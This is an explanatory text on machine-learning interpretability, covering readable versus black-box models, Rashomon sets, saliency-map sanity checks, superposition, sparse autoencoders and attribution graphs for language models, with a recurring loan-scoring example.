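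A partial dependence plot of the network would probably have shown the asthma effect too, if someone had drawn one. The advantage of the GA²M is that its 56 terms are the whole model, so people can check all of it. But they still need medical knowledge to recognise a bad term, and the graphs could not show that treatment caused the effect. Deleting a term may also fix the problem only temporarily, because a retrained model could learn the same pattern from related columns such as wheezing.

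### Breiman's case for black boxes

Leo Breiman, the inventor of random forests, thought that people usually have to give up accuracy to get a simple model. His essay "Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures" (2001) contrasts two ways of working. Most statisticians assumed a formula for how nature produces the data and then estimated its weights. A minority treated nature as unknown and judged a model by its predictions on new cases. Breiman sided with the minority because the weights of a model that predicts badly describe the model and may have little to do with nature. On each of ten data sets, forests made fewer errors than single trees, though the margins varied widely.

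| Error on new cases | Forest | Single tree |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising letters | 3.4% | 12.4% |
| Breast cancer | 2.9% | 5.9% |
| Types of glass | 22.0% | 30.4% |
| Diabetes | 24.2% | 25.3% |

One of Breiman's examples concerned 155 hepatitis patients, 32 of whom died. Predicting that everyone would survive gave an error of 20.6%. Logistic regression on all 19 features lowered it to 17.4%, and a random forest to 12.3%. Judging by the regression's weights, features 7 and 11 mattered most, but a regression on those two alone had an error of 22.9%, worse than predicting that everyone would survive. Permutation importance for the forest was highest for features 12 and 17, which were strongly correlated, and either one alone gave an error of 14.3%. Breiman concluded that statisticians should seek accurate information, which a black box can provide, and not interpretability for its own sake.

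The same example partly supports Rudin. Logistic regression on feature 12 alone had an error of 15.7%, which is lower than the full regression's, and it misclassified only about five more patients than the forest. The forest helped find the right feature, and a hospital could then have used the one-feature model. Rudin also accepts black boxes as a step in analysis, for example to find out how much accuracy is possible.

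In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, Rudin (2025) replies that Breiman compared black boxes only with linear models and with trees grown one split at a time. Additive models and optimised trees predict better and can still fit on a page. She quotes Bruce Hoadley of the credit-scoring company Fair, Isaac, now FICO, who told Breiman in 2001 that a scorecard had slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 weights. Breiman called this an exception. In 2018, FICO ran a contest to build a black box and explain it. Rudin's team instead entered an additive model that did as well as the black boxes and won a prize.

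In Rudin's theory, this happens because the outcomes are noisy. Two borrowers with identical records may have different outcomes, and no model can predict that difference from the records. A picture of a chair, by contrast, always contains a chair, so a more complex model can keep improving. When data is noisy, complex models that fit chance patterns do worse, and many models end up with about the same accuracy. A large enough collection of good models probably includes a simple one.

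The word "probably" is needed because the argument requires simple models that can closely approximate the complex ones, and an analyst cannot easily tell in advance whether a data set meets that condition. Breiman's table gives the argument mixed support. The forest's advantage was smallest for diabetes, where its predictions were wrong about a quarter of the time, but large for types of glass, which were almost as hard to predict.

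### The accuracy gap in 2025 and 2026

Recent comparisons support Rudin when the readable model is an EBM and the black box is a set of boosted trees. *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026) tested six methods on 40 data sets. EBMs had an average AUC of 0.9188, against 0.9174 for LightGBM and 0.9168 for XGBoost, two programs for boosted trees. Their lead came from the 16 artificial data sets. On the 24 real ones, the published averages imply about 0.908 for EBMs and 0.909 for LightGBM, practically a tie. The paper's own models, which are more compact, scored 0.9105 and 0.9048 overall, about one percentage point below the EBMs.

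Simpler readable models can do far worse than XGBoost, but the gap varies by data set. *XNNTab* (2025) compared methods on seven data sets using the F1 score, which is 1 for a perfect classifier and falls with both missed cases and false alarms. On one data set, logistic regression scored 0.701 and XGBoost 0.716. On another, logistic regression scored 0.358 and XGBoost 0.974, although a single decision tree reached 0.932. The gap can be large even where XGBoost scores poorly. On a third data set, XGBoost scored 0.638, the tree 0.448 and logistic regression 0.224.

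The choice among readable models also depends on the task. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared them on 216 real data sets. EBMs and symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula, did best at predicting quantities. For yes/no outcomes, the ranking was not stable, and the properties of a data set did not reliably predict which method would do best.

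Neural networks have become more competitive on tabular data. *Beyond Black-Box Predictions* (2025) notes that one of them, FT-Transformer, can beat XGBoost on some data sets, and reports that an additive version came close to its accuracy. TabPFN is a greater challenge. Its developers train the network once, on millions of artificial tables. To score an applicant, it takes the lender's table of past customers and the applicant's row, and outputs a prediction without further training. In January 2025, Noah Hollmann and colleagues reported in *Nature* that it outperformed tuned boosted trees on data sets of up to 10,000 rows. Ana's score would then depend on the network's weights and on every past customer in the table, and there would be no lender-specific formula to read.

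None of the four comparisons above includes TabPFN, so a tie between EBMs and boosted trees does not show that EBMs match the best black box. Rudin wrote in 2025 that complex networks had not improved predictions on many noisy problems, and could not. TabPFN's average gains do not refute this, since they might come from the less noisy tables, but they are a good reason for lenders to test the claim on their own data.

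Readable models also help people find mistakes in the data, an advantage that benchmarks miss because they hold the data fixed. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York's power grid, the methods differed by at most 1% on any fixed version of the data. Engineers who could read the models found errors in the records and false assumptions, and correcting those improved the predictions more than changing the method did.

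### Equally good models, different stories

Breiman named the *Rashomon effect* after a Japanese film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same events. The *Rashomon set* contains every model in a chosen class that predicts almost as well as the best one:

error of the model ≤ lowest error in the class + ε

where the analyst chooses the tolerance ε. With 30 features, there are about 140,000 possible regressions on five of them. Breiman found that many usually have an error within 1% of the lowest, and they can point to entirely different features. Trees are just as unstable. When he removed a random 2–3% of the training cases, he could get a quite different tree with almost the same error.

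A readable model therefore shows exactly how it computes a score, but it is an uncertain guide to anything else. The additive loan model gives income 55 points. But income and postcode are identical in the data, so the training program could give the 55 points to postcode instead, or give 155 to income and −100 to postcode, without changing any real applicant's score. A penalty on large weights would lead to 27.5 points each. That makes the weights stable, but it still does not show which of the two features matters for repayment.

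In 2019 Aaron Fisher, Rudin and Francesca Dominici proposed reporting a feature's importance as a range, from lowest to highest. Their *model class reliance*, as Borgonovo and colleagues explain, considers the feature's importance across all the models in the Rashomon set. In the loan example, the permutation importance of income is 1,625 under the original formula, 0 if the formula uses postcode instead, and 6,875 with the extra term 100·*I*·(1 − *P*). A larger extra term would raise income's importance without limit, so the range depends on which models the analyst allows. Savings have an importance of 225 in every model that scores all real applicants correctly, because shuffling savings produces only kinds of applicant that exist. The lender can be sure that savings matter, but not that income matters more than postcode.

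Newer programs can list every good small tree for a data set, or represent the set of good additive models. Rudin's group has also trained many good models on resampled versions of the data and combined their importance scores into a distribution for each feature. Rudin considers it an advantage to have many accurate models, because experts can pick the one that makes most sense to them. A lender could also pick the one whose reasons look most harmless. The choice can decide individual cases, because two models that each misjudge 10% of applicants may disagree on as many as 20%.

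Size also limits how readable a model is. Rudin cites the finding that people can keep about seven things in mind at once, and the pneumonia model has 56 terms. People can study the terms one at a time, but few could predict the total for a new patient without a computer. Billa and colleagues found no objective way to compare readability across types of model, so they used measures such as the number of branches in a tree.

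### Requiring readable models

Rudin suggests that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should be allowed to use a black box if an equally accurate readable model exists. Her weaker proposal would only require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate readable methods are on the same task. She expects companies that sell predictions to resist, because a three-rule list is hard to charge for. Readable models also take more skilled work, and Billa and colleagues found that methods designed to keep models small took significantly longer to train.

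The stronger rule depends on people making better decisions with a model they can read. In the apartment-price experiments, people who saw a model's weights were less likely to correct its worst mistakes, so a readable model still needs testing with its users. The weaker rule doesn't depend on better decisions, and it fits the evidence on accuracy, which varies from one data set to the next. In credit, a readable model also makes it easier to give refused applicants the reasons they are due. A lender that uses a scorecard can take those reasons directly from the points the applicant lost, while one that uses boosted trees has to choose an explanation method and defend its assumptions.

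## Why these methods fell short on deep networks

Most of the methods described so far explain a model through its named inputs. This works for a lender's table, but a deep network that labels photographs takes in pixels, and one that writes text takes in *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words. Researchers adapted the older methods to these networks, with mixed results. Some also shifted from asking which inputs mattered to asking what the network computes between input and output.

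### Inputs without fixed meanings

Ranking a pixel's importance over all photographs makes little sense, because the pixel at a given position may show part of a wolf's ear in one photograph and snow in the next, whereas a column called "income" holds income in every row. A score for one pixel in one photograph means only a little, because the pixel's neighbours carry nearly the same information and changing it alone seldom matters. There are also too many scores to read, since a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for these networks, consists of 150,528 numbers.

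In 2016 Ribeiro and colleagues got round this by applying LIME to *segments*, patches of similar neighbouring pixels. In one example, Google's Inception network labelled a picture of a dog with an acoustic guitar as "electric guitar", with a probability of 32%. LIME highlighted the fretboard, which looks much the same on both kinds of guitar. This explanation is useful, but it works because the segments lined up with an object that people have a word for. It also doesn't show how the network recognised a fretboard.

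### Removing part of an image or a sentence

Few training photographs contain grey patches like the ones LIME creates, so the network has to extrapolate for nearly every altered copy. An analyst can fill the patches with something else, but the scores then depend on what the analyst chooses. Sarpong and Commey mention blurred copies as reference points for images, and paraphrases for sentences.

Even a simple reference can make an explanation blind to part of the picture. Integrated gradients, for example, gives each pixel the score

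(pixel − reference pixel) × average gradient between the reference image and the real one

If the reference is a black image, the first factor is 0 for every black pixel, so the method can never show that a network recognised a black dog by its fur.

In text, deleting "not" from "not good" reverses the meaning instead of leaving it unknown. Deleting a fragment can also create a false fact. *TabSHAP* (Chaudhary, Agarwal and Alladi, 2026) gives the example of "Age: 50", which becomes "Age: 0" if an analyst removes the "5".

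### Shapley-style scores for a language model that reads tables

TabSHAP avoids such fragments because its text still has named fields. Chaudhary and colleagues trained a language model with eight billion weights to classify rows written out as text, such as "age:50 workclass:private". To hide a feature, they delete its whole field. They then compare the model's class probabilities with and without the missing fields:

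value of a set of fields = 1 − (divergence from the full-row probabilities) / ln 2

The *Jensen–Shannon divergence* used here is 0 if the two probability distributions are identical and ln 2 if they do not overlap. A feature's score is the average value of the sampled feature sets that include it minus the average value of those that do not. The researchers acknowledge that this only approximates a Shapley value. They use at most 800 sets per row, about 5% of the possible sets for a table with 14 features, and each set requires another run of the language model.

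On data about income and heart disease, deleting the fields TabSHAP ranked highest lowered the model's confidence faster than deleting fields at random. It also lowered confidence faster than deleting fields in the order given by TreeSHAP for an XGBoost model, but that ranking explains a different model, so this was an easy comparison. The test also favours TabSHAP because it removes fields the same way TabSHAP does. TabSHAP's scores are based on divergence, which has no sign, so a high score does not show whether a field made the predicted class more or less likely.

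The rankings of input fields for the language model and XGBoost had a correlation of 0.65 on the income data. The language model relied more on occupation and education, and XGBoost more on numerical fields such as hours worked. Chaudhary and colleagues attribute this to what the language model had learned about words before it saw the table. That is plausible, but scores for the input fields cannot confirm it.

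### Saliency maps and the sanity checks

Researchers could use gradients to score pixels without removing any. A *saliency map* shows the highest-scoring pixels as the brightest, and in the simplest version the score is the gradient itself. These maps are often noisy, so researchers developed variations that looked cleaner. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether the maps depended on what the network had learned.

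One way to test a saliency map is to replace the trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output to the input. This destroys what the network has learned, so a map that explains the network should change.

| Method | How it scores a pixel | Effect of random weights |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Rate at which the output changes with the pixel | Map changes |
| GradCAM | Gradient at the last convolutional layer, which gives a coarse map | Map changes |
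| Gradient × input | Gradient multiplied by the pixel's value | Outline remains, signs change |
| Integrated gradients | Gradients added up from a reference image | Outline remains, signs change |
| Guided backpropagation | Gradient, with negative values set to zero on the way back through the network | Map barely changes |
| Guided GradCAM | Guided backpropagation multiplied by GradCAM | Map barely changes |

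A gradient × input map can show a digit's outline even when the network's weights are random. If the digit is white on a black background, the background pixels are 0, so their scores are 0 whatever the weights are. Random weights scramble only the scores inside the digit, and someone judging the map by eye could easily think that the network had found the digit.

In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on images with shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95% of the labels. The networks could only guess the labels of new images, but guided backpropagation still highlighted most of the digit, which would have looked like a sensible explanation. The researchers also ran an edge detector, a simple program that finds outlines without training, and its pictures closely resembled some of the saliency maps.

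Later research showed that the tests are also flawed. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, proved that pure noise scores very well on a common measure of how much a map changes, because two noisy maps have nothing in common. They also pointed out that randomising only the upper layers leaves the lower ones intact. If the lower layers do not respond to a patch of grass, the patch stays irrelevant however the upper layers change, and a faithful map should still leave it dark. When they hid parts of images to see which mattered to the output, guided backpropagation did substantially better than the plain gradient.

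Results also depend on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images that contained two objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted the right object and passed the test. The original result is still hard to dismiss, because the maps barely changed even after every layer was randomized. Researchers still use the check, as in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), which applies it to a new image classifier. The check can identify maps worth investigating, but passing it is weak evidence that a map is right.

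### Copies too large to read

A tree or rule set that closely matches a deep network can be very large, even if the network does something simple. Suppose a network detects a bright square of 3 by 3 pixels anywhere in a black-and-white picture of 28 by 28. The square can be in 26 × 26 = 676 places. An exact set of if-then rules about pixels needs one rule for each place, and each rule has nine conditions, which makes 6,084 conditions in total. For a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, it needs 49,284 rules.

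A *convolutional* network does the same job by applying nine weights at every position. The shortest description of this network is therefore its internal step, "look for a bright square everywhere", rather than a list of inputs. But researchers can only describe that step if they can tell what the internal units represent.

### Units with more than one meaning

MofN needed units that were either on or off and that kept their meanings during training. Deep networks seldom meet either condition. *Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) calls a representation *local* if each unit stands for one thing. In a *distributed* representation, many neurons represent each concept and each neuron helps to represent many concepts (University of Toronto lecture slides).

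For example, one unit in a lending network might encode income plus savings, and another income minus savings. Income is then half the sum of the two units, and neither unit represents it alone. A rule about just one of them would be hard to interpret, even though together they preserve both income and savings.

*Superposition* goes further, because the network represents more concepts than it has units. Suppose two units have to represent three concepts.

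| Concept in the picture | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | 1 | 0 |
| Car | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Guitar | −0.5 | −0.87 |

To check for a concept, a later layer multiplies the two units' values by the numbers in that concept's row, adds the results and sets any negative total to 0. For a picture of a dog, this correctly gives 1 for "dog" and 0 for the other two concepts. If a dog and a car appear together, the units hold 0.5 and 0.87, and both concepts get 0.5 instead of 1. If all three concepts appear, their values cancel, both units hold 0 and the layer detects none of them. The scheme works well only if the concepts rarely occur together.

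Unit 1 responds to all three concepts, so no single label fits it. Researchers call such a unit *polysemantic*. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) quotes a 2017 report of a real neuron that responded to two types of animal faces and to car bodies. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) explains that larger networks have more room for this because a space with many dimensions contains a great many almost perpendicular directions.

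The evidence that superposition causes polysemantic neurons in real networks is partly indirect. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) produced superposition and polysemantic neurons in small networks and argued that the results fit what researchers see in large ones, but expressed much less confidence that the exact geometry would carry over. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) notes that a network can also have polysemantic neurons without superposition, as in the lending example, where two units represent two concepts.

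### Looking inside the network

Researchers gave several reasons for studying the inside of networks. Been Kim and colleagues introduced concept vectors in 2018 partly because image classifiers work on low-level inputs, such as pixels, instead of concepts that people use. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), a study from the AI company Anthropic, describes the main obstacle as neurons mixing unrelated concepts, which makes them poor units of explanation. It does not give the failure of SHAP or LIME as its motive.

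A *probe* is a simple model, usually linear, that predicts a chosen property from a network's internal values. If a probe can predict from these values whether a sentence is true, the network holds information about truth, but this does not prove that the network uses it.

A *concept vector* is a direction in the space of a network's internal values. To find the direction for "striped", researchers collect striped pictures and other pictures, then fit a linear boundary between the network's internal values for the two groups. The vector is perpendicular to this boundary. Researchers then measure whether a small step in that direction raises the network's output for "zebra".

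A *circuit* is a set of internal parts that together carry out a task. One well-known circuit helps language models repeat patterns. If "Aunt Sally" appears in a text and "Aunt" appears again later, the circuit finds the word that followed "Aunt" the first time and predicts "Sally". Researchers test a proposed circuit by switching off or replacing its parts and checking whether the output changes as expected.

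*Sparse autoencoders* look for concepts without a list chosen in advance. They approximate a layer's internal values *x* as

*x* ≈ Σ *z*ⱼ *d*ⱼ

where each *d*ⱼ is a learned direction and *z*ⱼ is how strongly it is active. Training penalises active directions, so only a few are in use at once. Researchers often call these directions "features", but "latents", another common name, avoids confusion with the columns of a table.

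### Sanity checks for sparse autoencoders

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied the test of Adebayo and colleagues to sparse autoencoders. They trained the autoencoders on language models with up to 6.9 billion weights and on copies with random weights. They then had a language model describe each latent and scored the description by how well it predicted where the latent was active. In many settings, especially for larger models, the scores were similar for trained and random networks.

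The automatic scores miss a difference between trained and random networks that other tests detect. Latents in random networks mostly responded to one token or a few, while those in the later layers of trained networks responded to a wider range. *SAEBench* (2025) also found that autoencoders for a trained model did significantly better than those for a random one on most tests that used known concepts.

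In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested autoencoders on data they had generated from 3,200 known directions in a 100-dimensional space, with some directions much more common than others. Four types of autoencoder each explained 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the directions and the fourth recovered 43%. An autoencoder can therefore reproduce data closely using the wrong directions, like the copy of the loan model that used postcode.

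Researchers compared ordinary autoencoders trained on real language models with versions whose directions or patterns of activity were random or stayed close to random starting values. The random and near-random versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for the ordinary ones, and 0.73 against 0.72 for making targeted changes to the model. One of these versions was less random than it sounds, because its directions only had to keep a cosine similarity of 0.8 with their starting values (1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones). A direction that started perpendicular to a concept could still reach a similarity of 0.6 with it. The results show that the usual scores are too easy to achieve, but they don't show that trained autoencoders find nothing.

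### Attribution graphs as surrogates

An *attribution graph* links latents into an account of one output. Ameisen and colleagues build it in four steps:

1. Train a *transcoder*, which imitates the network's layers of ordinary neurons with latents that are rarely active.
2. Put the transcoder in place of those layers to get a *replacement model*.
3. For one prompt, add back whatever the transcoder got wrong, and hold fixed the network's *attention*, which controls how information moves between tokens.
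4. Calculate how much each active latent contributes to later latents and to the output, and remove the minor ones.

Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues describe a graph of how a small language model completes "The state containing Dallas has its capital in". Latents for Texas became active first, followed by latents that promote the word "Austin", and a direct path also led from Dallas to Austin. Scores for the input words could show that "Dallas" mattered, but not that the model used Texas as an intermediate step.

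The replacement model is a surrogate, so its fidelity matters just as it did for TREPAN's trees. Ameisen and colleagues compare it to earlier work on proxy models. Their largest replacement model for an 18-layer research model predicted the same next token as the original in 50% of cases. They excluded tokens that the original predicted wrongly or with at least 80% confidence, so the figure could differ for ordinary text.

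Step 3 makes the outputs match exactly, but only for the prompt in question, as *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) also notes. The loan example shows why this is not enough. The linear copy 2.5 + 55·*I* + 15·*S* gives Ana 72.5, and an error term of 7.5 raises this to 80. If Ana then lost her savings, the corrected copy would give her 65 and approve the loan, while the real model would give her 50 and refuse it.

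Researchers therefore change something inside the original network and check whether the graph predicted the effect. Ameisen and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.72 between predicted and actual effects for pairs of latents. When they made the same changes in the original and replacement models, the effects were similar one layer later but became less similar over further layers. *DifFRACT* (2026), which traces circuits in an image generator, also runs its tests in the original network, because a graph can be consistent with the replacement model and still be wrong about the original.

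Size is again a problem. The table shows what happened when Ameisen and colleagues pruned the graph for one prompt. The completeness score measures how much of the input to the graph's important parts the graph accounts for.

| Latents and other nodes kept | Completeness |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues found in *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs* (2026) that a small part of a language model can reproduce the full model's most likely next tokens, which suggests that some summaries can be short. But people still do much of the summarising. In *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), human experts derive the final circuit from the graph.

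Some computations do not appear in the graph. Because step 3 holds attention fixed, the graph for "Aunt Sally" shows that the earlier "Sally" led to the prediction but not why the model attended to it. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* presents a method that traces the causes of attention without a replacement model. In other cases, the error terms hide the important steps. When Ameisen and colleagues gave a model a scrambled request for malware, nearly all the nodes for the scrambled words were errors, so they could not trace why it refused.

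### Old and new methods compared

Circuit analysis returns to the aim of decompositional rule extraction, which was to explain a network by its parts, though the parallel is clearer in hindsight than in the reasons researchers gave at the time. Towell and Shavlik had already warned that rules extracted from a reasonably complex network would differ from it unless they copied it exactly, mainly because the effects of many weak links add up. The error terms in an attribution graph at least show part of the difference between the explanation and the network. Sparse autoencoders and transcoders also look for new units when the existing ones have no clear meaning, which MofN could not do.

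An attribution graph is a local explanation and has the usual limits of one. Lindsey and colleagues point out that it can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but not directly how it adds numbers in general. Other research suggests that language models represent numbers along a helix and add them using trigonometry, while the graphs show something more like a lookup table. Both accounts may produce the right answers, so matching the model's outputs cannot show which is closer to the method the network uses.

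The new methods also require far more computation. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a transcoder for a language model with two billion weights takes about 210 hours on an H100, a high-end AI chip, not counting the work of producing graphs. A lender that uses boosted trees gains nothing from these methods, because its data columns already have names and TreeSHAP is fast and exact. The choice is less clear for a language model that reads tables. TabSHAP can show that occupation mattered to a prediction, but finding out whether the model used it to infer something else, such as education or sex, requires looking inside the model.
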